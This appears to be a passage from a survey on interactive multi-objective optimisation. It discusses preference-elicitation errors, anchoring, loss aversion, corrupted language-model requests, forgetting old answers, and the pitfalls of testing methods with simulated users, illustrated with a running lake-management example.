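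Majority voting works only if the errors are independent. Suppose a user misreads 10% of questions, giving the same wrong answer every time, and answers the rest incorrectly one time in nine. A single answer is then wrong 20% of the time, with half of the errors due to misunderstandings. Asking each of two questions three times gets both right in only 76% of cases, and more repetition cannot raise this above 81%. If every error were a lasting one, the figure would stay at 64% however often the questions were repeated.

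Repeating a question also makes the system overconfident if it assumes that errors are independent. Under that assumption, three identical answers raise even odds to 64 to 1. If all the errors are lasting ones, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, the same as after one answer. A person who remembers their earlier answer may also just repeat it, which turns even a slip into a lasting error.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or option one sees, is a lasting bias of this kind. In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997), Buchanan and Corner had people solve a production scheduling problem with three objectives in two ways. The starting point significantly affected the final choice with the Zionts–Wallenius method, which began from a fixed solution, but had no significant effect when people explored the options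 freely. The structure of a method can therefore introduce bias.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, measured how anchoring affects the shape of the utility function. They asked 320 people from six European countries to imagine renting a flat and to name a middle rent, so that a drop from €1,500 to that rent would be worth as much to them as a further drop to €700. One group first considered low suggestions of €860 and €1,020, and another considered high ones of €1,340 and €1,180. On a scale where 0 is the lowest rent and 1 the highest, answers averaged 0.42 in the low group and 0.49 in the high group. For a similar question about commuting distance, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45.

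The standard procedure ends by checking whether a person's middle points are consistent with one another. Sun and colleagues point out that this check can miss anchoring, because a bias that moves all the points in the same direction leaves them consistent. Two remedies did better, which were giving no suggestion and giving one low and one high suggestion. The average middle rent was 0.43 with no suggestion and 0.45 or 0.46 with both, depending on the order. For commuting distance, the remedies gave 0.39 to 0.41, about the same as the low suggestions did, so their benefit there is harder to judge.

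Ordinary inattention was common too. Of the 404 people who completed the questionnaire, 84 gave values outside the allowed range or the same value for every middle point, so the researchers excluded them.

A second study, *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), used the same questionnaire and pool of recruits, so it isn't fully independent evidence. It calculated each person's weights for rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops twice, once from trade-offs against their most important attribute and once from trade-offs against their least important one. The average weight on the middle attribute was 0.27 with the first method and 0.33 with the second, and for one person the two weights differed by 0.66. The researchers' explanation is that people adjust an attribute upwards from its worst level and stop too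 soon, which pushes the weights in opposite directions in the two methods.

Combining both sets of answers gave the middle attribute a weight of 0.30. Sun and colleagues conclude that asking from both ends reduces the bias. That is plausible, but combining two sets of answers will usually give a weight between the two, and nobody knows these people's true weights.

### People who contradict themselves

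In Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, 72 management students in Helsinki each chose one of 33 washing machines, judged on three criteria, and then one of 43 real homes, judged on five. In each round, a student set a target for every criterion, the system showed a series of options leading towards the targets, and the student picked a favourite. Students could continue as long as they wanted, but stopped after an average of 1.9 rounds for the washing machines and 2.3 for the homes.

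Even in such short sessions, 32% of the students contradicted themselves at least once over the washing machines and 18% over the homes. In nearly all of these cases, the student finally chose an option that they had been shown earlier and passed over. Only six students did this in both problems, so there was no sign that some people are always inconsistent. Two of the researchers, suspecting that the students hadn't taken the task seriously, tried it themselves and made the same kind of contradiction.

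The students may have been exploring, since no choice committed them to anything. Korhonen and colleagues doubt this because two rounds leave little room for exploration. They also admit that some students may have been indifferent between two options and had to pick one anyway. (Some of the answer formats described earlier let users say that neither option is better.)

Their own explanation is loss aversion. In prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge an option by its gains and losses relative to a reference point, and losses count for more than equal gains. Suppose a lake user gives both objectives a weight of 0.5 but counts losses 1.8 times as much as gains. Moving from C to B gains 3 units of irrigation, which count for 1.5, and loses 2 units of flood safety, which count for 1.8, so a user who starts at C stays there. The next table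 shows where this user ends up from each starting point.

| Session starts at | Best move, with net gain | Session ends at |
|---|---|---|
| A | To B, 0.2 | B |
| B | None | B |
| C | None | C |
| D | To C, 1.1 | C |

This user makes no mistakes and would give the same answers if asked again, but the final policy depends entirely on where the session started. A system that fits one fixed utility function to answers from several sessions would treat the differences between sessions as noise.

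The experiment's evidence for loss aversion is weaker than it first looks. Of the 45 students who answered enough questions about homes, 39 gave answers that fitted a model with steeper slopes for losses, but the answers of 19 of those 39 also fitted an ordinary linear model. The loss-averse model is hard to contradict with so few answers per student because it has two weights for every criterion. *Descriptive and prescriptive modelling of preferences*, a thesis, also found prospect theory a reasonable model for many people, and it develops an interactive method that eliminates inferior options for users with this kind of utility.

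The experiment also shows that a linear model can fail to fit people's choices. In the washing machine problem, 42 of the 72 students chose a machine that no linear weights would select, compared with 4 of 71 in the homes problem. Linear weights also fail for the lake user who insists on at least 7 for flood safety, because none fit a preference for policy E over both B and C. A system that assumes linear weights and an error rate would treat this preference as a mistake. Asking again would show that the model is wrong, because a user who makes random mistakes would sometimes change an answer, and this user never does.

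### When a fifth of the requests are wrong

The bandit algorithm MO-PQUCB learns partly from requests such as "cheap and clean hotel", which a language model may have to turn into a ranking of objectives. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* studies what happens when some of these rankings are wrong. With probability ε, an adversary who has seen all the earlier data shuffles the user's weights among the objectives, in any way it chooses, before the ranking is generated. Otherwise, the ranking reflects the user's true weights.

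The lake user with weights of 3 on irrigation and 1 on flood safety names irrigation first in 88% of requests. If 20% of the requests have the two weights swapped, irrigation comes first only 73% of the time, and a system that doesn't account for the swaps would estimate the difference between the weights as 1 instead of 2. If half are swapped, each objective comes first half the time, so the requests carry no information about which matters more. If more than half are swapped, flood safety appears to be the priority.

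The paper proves that this limit is general. Even if every request ranks all k objectives, no method can guarantee an error in the estimated weights, after L requests, smaller than the order of

1 / [(1 − 2ε)√(kL)],

and once ε gets close to 1/2, the error need not shrink at all. By this formula, compensating for 20% corruption takes about 2.8 times as many requests, and compensating for 40% takes 25 times as many.

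To resist corruption, the robust version of the algorithm gives every request j its own correction δⱼ and minimises

Σⱼ ℓ(Sⱼ; w + δⱼ) + η Σⱼ ‖δⱼ‖,

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of ranking Sⱼ under the corrected weights. The second term penalises corrections, so most of them stay at exactly zero. A request gets one only if it fits the user's other requests badly. The number η sets how badly it must fit. Because the penalty applies to the length of the whole vector δⱼ, it switches the correction on or off for all objectives together, which gives the method its name, the group-wise Lasso.

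Each user's regret over T rounds is then at most on the order of

√(T log T) + √(εT) log T.

The first term is the regret with clean requests. The second term is no larger than the first when ε is at most about 1/log T. For a constant ε such as 0.2, the second term eventually dominates, and the bound grows at the same rate as the bound for learning from ratings alone. The guarantee therefore shows a clear benefit only when corruption is rare. The algorithm also relies more on ratings as ε rises, so it needs a reasonable estimate of ε as input.

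The experiments were more favourable than the theory. With 20% corruption, the robust version had lower regret than all the comparison methods. Most of those methods don't use requests, which suggests that requests were still useful when one in five was corrupted. On synthetic data, regret rose with the corruption rate but stayed manageable.

In another test, on hotel reviews, a language model wrote a traveller's request from a ranking, and the same model then tried to recover the ranking from the request. The researchers shuffled some rankings beforehand and made some requests vague, such as "Please recommend a hotel for a business trip." Regret again rose only gradually for each of the five language models tested.

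The corruption model covers only random errors in requests and assumes that ratings are never corrupted. If a language model always misread one user's favourite phrase, most of that user's requests could be wrong, exceeding the one-half limit. Only the ratings could then correct the mistake. The paper also assumes that each user's average weights never change and leaves changing preferences to future work.

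### What forgetting costs

A system can adapt to changing preferences by giving old answers less influence. With a discount factor γ, an answer from j questions ago counts γʲ times as much as the latest one. In a Bayesian model, this means raising the answer's likelihood to the power γʲ. Zionts and Wallenius's cruder rule drops the oldest constraints when answers conflict.

If preferences haven't changed, forgetting wastes good answers. Suppose each answer acts as a measurement of w with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.3, and the system averages the measurements. With γ = 0.9, the discounted average is never more accurate than a plain average of

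(1 + γ) / (1 − γ) = 19

answers, however many the user has given. The next table compares the two averages after 50 answers. In the second row, w fell from 0.5 to 0.3 just before the last ten answers, perhaps because of a flood.

| | Chance of the right policy, all answers equal | Chance of the right policy, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| w has always been 0.5, so B is best | 99% | 92% |
| w fell to 0.3 ten answers ago, so C is best | 8% | 66% |

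When nothing has changed, forgetting raises the chance of a wrong choice from 1% to 8%. After a change, forgetting gives the system a reasonable chance of detecting it, while the plain average is still 0.46 and favours B. In this example, forgetting is worthwhile if the chance of such a change is above about 11%. The chance is probably far below that in a four-minute session like those of the Amsterdam traffic experts, but it could easily be above it for a lake operator who uses the system for years.

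Change detection tries to avoid this drawback by keeping every answer until there is evidence of a change. The system could compare the average of the last ten answers with that of the 40 before them and raise an alarm if they differ by more than two standard errors. This test would detect the drop from 0.5 to 0.3 about 45% of the time, or 67% of the time with 20 new answers instead of ten. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. After an alarm, the system should keep the old answers for now. It can ask the user whether anything has changed, which may make dozens of other questions unnecessary.

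### Is a changed answer a mistake?

Most statistical methods in this field assume that the user has a fixed utility function and that answers vary around it. Under this assumption, a changed answer is another noisy measurement, and the system should keep both the old and new answers. Zintgraf and colleagues kept contradictory comparisons and found that removing them made no significant difference. The MO-PQUCB paper similarly cites users changing their minds as one reason for testing with corrupted requests.

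Researchers who watch people make decisions often think a user's later answer is better informed and should replace the earlier one. Afsar, Podkopaev and Miettinen (2020), in *Data-driven Interactive Multiobjective Optimization*, say that preferences vary a great deal in the learning phase, when users are still finding out what is possible. One advantage they see in interactive methods is that users can correct mistakes that came from incomplete knowledge.

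The choice between the two views can matter a lot. Suppose a lake user first prefers C to B, watches simulations of both policies, and then prefers B to C. With a 20% error rate, the two answers cancel out if the system keeps both, and the probability that w is above 0.4 returns to its starting value of 0.6. If the new answer replaces the old one, the probability is 0.86. Replacing the old answer is right if the simulations taught the user something, but not if the user simply slipped the second time.

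The system can often resolve a conflict between two answers by showing the user both and asking which one stands. The withdrawn answer is no longer evidence of what the user wants, so the system can delete it without discounting the user's other answers from the same period. But people who see their earlier answers may stick to them just to appear consistent. A sensible compromise is to ask a check question without showing the earlier answers, and to show them only if the new answer conflicts with them.

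The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 paper, which both anchoring studies by Sun's group cite, that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of recalling ones they already have. If so, there may be no true weight for noisy answers to approximate. Sun and colleagues accept this, so they measure bias by how much value functions differ between starting points, without claiming that any of the functions is correct. Selection loss is then also hard to define, because it compares policies by the user's true utility.

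Constructed preferences can still be more or less stable, and a system can test how stable they are. Korhonen and colleagues recommend using several starting points and several ways of presenting a problem, to help users reconcile the different solutions they reach. The loss-averse lake user would reach B when starting from A, and C when starting from D. The system could then show B and C side by side, with neither marked as the current choice, and ask which one the user would keep.

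## Can simulated users show that a method works?

With a simulated user, the researcher writes the true utility function and so can calculate the selection loss exactly, which is rarely possible with people. This is one reason most results in this field come from simulated users. How far those results apply to people depends on how the simulated user produces its answers.

### Why people are hard to test with

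Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021) point out in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* that people learn about a problem while they solve it. Someone who tries two methods on the lake problem starts the second already knowing roughly what the policies can achieve. Researchers therefore need several groups who use the methods in different orders. Testing four methods in all 24 possible orders, with ten people per order, requires 240 people. These people should also understand the problem and care about the result, and it is hard to find that many in a specialized field such as traffic engineering. A simulated user doesn't learn between sessions unless it is programmed to, and it can repeat a session thousands of times.

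The survey covers 48 experiments from 45 papers.

| Who gave the answers | Experiments |
|---|---|
| One person | 18 |
| Several people | 12 |
| A utility function | 15 |
| An artificial decision maker | 3 |

Most of the experiments seem to have used people rather than simulated users, but many of those people were the researchers themselves. Of the 24 experiments that tested one interactive method without comparing it with others, 16 used human answers, and the researchers supplied the answers in all 16. Such experiments show how a method runs but give no evidence that it helps anyone. Experts in the problem's field took part in only four of the 48 experiments.

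Afsar and colleagues listed 15 properties that a good method should have and found that earlier experiments had measured only seven of them. Eighteen experiments tested whether the method reached the user's preferred option, six measured whether users felt convinced by the result, one measured mental effort, and none assessed the quality of the user interface.

They also found that 18 experiments used reference points, but none of these simulated the user with a utility function. The lake user's utility function shows that this user prefers B to C, but it doesn't determine whether they would ask for (7, 8) or (9, 9). Researchers therefore had to invent another kind of simulated user to test methods based on reference points.

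### How a simulated user produces an answer

The simplest design combines a fixed utility function with random error, as in the logistic and probit response models. *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* (2018) multiplies each utility by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation κ(1 − T/T_max), where T is the current generation of an evolutionary search and T_max is the last. The error shrinks to zero on the assumption that people become more consistent during the search. With κ = 0.1 and independent errors, the lake user with w = 0.5 would wrongly choose C over B 30% of the time at the start, 15% halfway through, and never at the end.

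With multiplication, adding 100 to every utility raises the initial error rate to 49%, even though it leaves the user's preferences unchanged.

López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2015), in *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO*, wanted to include mistakes that don't average out. Their "machine decision maker" has a true utility function over all the objectives but answers with a distorted version of it. The distortions come from earlier work by the decision analyst Theo Stewart:

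- **Omitted objectives.** The user cares about some objectives that the system doesn't model. When answering, the program treats them as equal for every option.
- **Mixed objectives.** Each objective in the system's model blends two that the user cares about. With a mixing share of 0.2, policy B's irrigation value would be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6.
- **Noise.** The program adds a random error to each utility.

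Suppose a lake user also cares about fish, with weights of 0.4 for irrigation, 0.4 for flood safety and 0.2 for fish. If B scores 2 for fish and C scores 6, C is better, with a utility of 6.4 compared with 6.0 for B. But the system doesn't model fish, so without noise the program picks B every time.

ADM-II, an artificial decision maker, doesn't start from a utility function at all. Afsar, Ruiz and Miettinen (2021), in *Comparing interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization methods with an artificial decision maker*, designed it to imitate the learning and decision phases of a real session:

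1. Run all the competing methods with the same computing budget, and pool the undominated solutions they find.
2. Draw evenly spread directions through the space of objectives, and assign each solution to the direction closest to it.
3. In the learning phase, ask for solutions near the direction that has the fewest.
4. When the learning phase ends, make the best-explored area the region of interest.
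5. In the decision phase, ask only for solutions within that region.

The program can express a request as a target, a range, a choice of good or bad solutions, or a pairwise comparison, so it can test methods that take different kinds of user input.

In the lake example, suppose the directions are pure irrigation, an equal balance and pure flood safety. A lies closest to the first, B and C to the second, and D to the third. During the learning phase, ADM-II would request more policies near A or D. If the phase ended now, ADM-II would settle on the balanced area because it has the most policies. This simulated user has no hidden favourite, so there is no selection loss to calculate. Afsar and colleagues instead count how many undominated solutions each method contributes to the pool. This count is a useful measure of how well a method explores where the program directs it, but it doesn't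 measure how well the method would satisfy a user. The requests also depend on the whole pool, so adding a third method can change what the program requests from the first two.

More recently, Yadav and Deb (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, used neural networks to build simulated users for STEM, NIMBUS and two similar methods. One network takes a solution and predicts which objectives the user would improve, keep or relax, and a second predicts the limits. The limits come from a formula that moves each objective towards a hidden target, with some random variation to represent human uncertainty.

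Suppose irrigation is at 8, the target is 6 and the possible values span 9 units. With a variation of 20% and a tolerance band 1 unit wide, the basic allowance is the smaller of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and (8 − 6) + 0.5 = 2.5. The formula multiplies this by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, so the simulated user lets irrigation fall by 1.4 to 2.2 units. The networks make such rules easy to share and rerun, but because they learn from the formula, they can't behave more like real users than it does.

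### What changes when the user is less ideal

López-Ibáñez and Knowles tried their machine decision maker on BC-EMOA, an evolutionary method that learns preferences from rankings. The simulated user ranked ten solutions at a time, up to three times per run. The test problems had five or seven objectives, and the true utility was linear. They compared a search that used the true utility directly, one that used the distorted utility directly, and one that had to learn the distorted utility from the rankings.

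Noise had little effect on the version that learned, and on one problem it helped. The effect of mixing objectives varied between problems. Omitting objectives worsened results the most, and with two missing, the results on some problems were more than twice as bad. Researchers at the time usually tested robustness by adding noise, which this method handled well.

Results on the DTLZ7 problem show how a test can hide such a failure. With noise, mixing and one or two omitted objectives, the version that learned and the version that had the distorted utility from the start both did far worse, measured by the true utility, than the search that used the true utility directly. But the first version did almost as well as the second, so learning seemed to have worked. A researcher who scored the method with the same utility function that produced the answers would have missed the failure.

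On DTLZ2, noise and mixing also sometimes reversed the order of two versions, so that the one that learned from rankings beat the one that used the distorted utility directly. Fitting a model to many answers may have smoothed out some of the noise.

In a 1996 simulation by Stewart, omitting one or two of seven criteria did little harm. The difference probably arises because Stewart's simulated users ranked a fixed set of 100 options, some of which would be good on the missing criteria anyway. A search that ignores an objective does nothing to find options that are good on it.

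Because López-Ibáñez and Knowles tested only one interactive method, their results can't show whether biases change which method is best. *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Algorithms* (Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles, 2021) compared two leading methods using a sigmoid (S-shaped) utility function. A lake user with this kind of utility function cares little about an extra unit of flood safety when safety is very poor or already excellent, but a great deal in between. The shape comes from behavioural economics and reproduces several human tendencies. On standard benchmarks with only two or three objectives, neither method consistently found the user's favourite solution. The same researchers continued this work in *On Benchmarking Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Algorithms* (2024).

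### When the user and the learner share a model

A test is circular if the simulated user answers from the same model that the learner assumes. In the lake example, this circularity can decide which method wins. Suppose the system has all five policies, A to E, and users answer truthfully. The linear method drops E, because no linear weights select it, and finds the best of the other four by halving the list. The single-peak method keeps all five, in the order A, B, E, C, D, and halves that list, first comparing E with C.

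The two methods are tested on two groups of simulated users. Users in the first group have linear utilities, with all weights equally likely. Users in the second have Chebyshev utilities, which depend only on the objective that is furthest behind its share, with all shares equally likely.

| | Wrong choices for linear users | Wrong choices for Chebyshev users |
|---|---|---|
| Linear method | 0% | 8% |
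| Single-peak method | 10% | 0% |

Each method makes no errors for the kind of user it assumes. The single-peak method gives C instead of B to linear users with w between 0.4 and 0.5. The linear method fails to give E to Chebyshev users whose irrigation share is between 0.42 and 0.5. A researcher who tested only one group would conclude that one method is clearly better, and more runs would only make that conclusion look more certain. Similarly, the 100,000 runs by Reymond and colleagues leave very little random error in their comparison of timings, but the result applies only to users with linear utilities.

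Several experiments described earlier have this weakness. The first tests of Interactive Thompson Sampling used linear users to test a linear learner, and Ozaki and colleagues used Chebyshev users to test a Chebyshev learner. Viappiani and Boutilier's system started with the same distribution that generated its users. The teachers in the *LEMUR* experiments were programs too. Circular tests are still useful, because a method that fails with its ideal user will probably fail with real ones. They can also reveal programming errors and show how many queries the method needs in the best case.

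### Harder tests

The table above suggests an easy improvement: test every method on users simulated from the other methods' models. At least one group of users should have a kind of utility that none of the methods assumes, such as a strict threshold. If the methods rank differently across groups, the researcher should report each group separately, because an average would depend on how many users of each kind the test happened to include.

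Another check is to change the simulated user's preferences during the session without telling the system. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) simulated several levels of this drift and tested ways to discard outdated or conflicting answers, which improved the final solutions. The system also uses the user's rankings to work out which objectives matter.

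An earlier version of that system could drop an objective as irrelevant once the search had optimised it. All the remaining solutions then scored about the same on that objective, so it no longer helped to explain the user's rankings. If every remaining lake policy scored 8 on flood safety, for example, the rankings would depend only on irrigation. A system that then ignored flood safety might start producing policies that flood the shore. Only a test that continues after the system has found good solutions would reveal this fault.

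Simulated users should also sometimes refuse to answer. López-Ibáñez and Knowles mention a 1985 model by Kornbluth in which the user can't decide when utilities fall within a certain range. Suppose the lake user with w = 0.5 refuses to choose whenever two utilities differ by 0.6 or less. This user can't decide between B and C, but prefers B to A. The refusal means w is between 0.28 and 0.52, so the system can recommend B with a loss of at most 0.6. A system that repeats the question until it gets an answer would never finish. The test should also include refusals for other reasons, such as strong conflict between the objectives, because a system that mistook those for near-ties would draw the wrong conclusion about w.

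The most convincing check is to fit the simulated user to some real people's answers and test whether it predicts the answers of others. Two benchmarks help in judging its accuracy. If 70% of people prefer B to C, a program that always answers B is right 70% of the time without using any information about individuals. If people give the same answer only 80% of the time when asked again a week later, a program that matches their first answers 76% of the time does nearly as well as their own second answers.

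A simulation that matches users' individual answers can still rank methods incorrectly. In the study by Zintgraf and colleagues, for example, ranking queries beat pairwise queries with simulated users but not with people.

Language models used as simulated users need the same checks. A model that plays "a lake operator who worries about last year's flood" could answer any type of question and explain its choices, which a utility function can't do. But its answers could sound human and still favour the wrong policy. They could also vary less than real people's, which would make users look easier to satisfy than they are.

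Using language models can also make a test circular. In the hotel-review test of MO-PQUCB, the same language model wrote and interpreted each traveller's request. A model may interpret its own phrasing more accurately than other phrasing, so a fairer test would use requests written by a different model or by real travellers.

### What only people can show

Yadav and Deb propose four measures for their benchmark: the number of times the method consults the user, the share of runs that reach the target, the remaining distance to it, and the number of solutions evaluated. A computer can calculate all four, but the next table includes measures that depend on how a person experiences the session.

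| Measure | With a simulated user | With people |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of the chosen policy | Exact, for the utility function in the program | Usually unknown |
| Number of queries | Exact, but the program decides when to stop | Exact, and shows when people want to stop |
| Difficulty of queries | A rough guess from how close the utilities are | Answer times, changed answers, ratings |
| Confidence in the choice | Not available | Ratings, willingness to act on the choice |
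| Workload | Not available | Questionnaires about effort and frustration |

The survey by Afsar and colleagues suggests that four of its 15 properties can be measured only with people: mental burden, interface quality, the feeling of control, and whether the user is convinced that the final option is the best one.

Even the number of queries means something different in a simulation, because sessions end for different reasons. In 27 of the surveyed experiments, the session ended when the user was satisfied, but none of those users were simulated. Simulated sessions usually end after a fixed number of rounds or when the estimated utility stops improving. The simulated users in the study by Huber and colleagues answered 62 to 80 questions each, while the students in the study by Korhonen and colleagues stopped after about two rounds. If a method needs 60 questions to outperform a simpler one,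 real users may stop before it reaches that point.

The difficulty of a question also depends on how much the user has to read, not only on the gap in utility. Comparing two traffic settings on 11 objectives means reading 22 numbers, even if one setting is much better. A researcher could build the effort of reading each number into a simulated user, but would have to study people to estimate that effort.

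Human ratings also have limits, because satisfied users may not have found their best option. The loss-averse lake user who starts at C and stays there could be completely confident in C, but would have been just as confident in B after starting at A. Having people choose for a fictional person, as in the job-offer experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues, partly solves this problem, because researchers can then measure true utility and ask about effort in the same session. Such experiments test how well people can use a method to express given preferences, but not how well it helps them work out their own.
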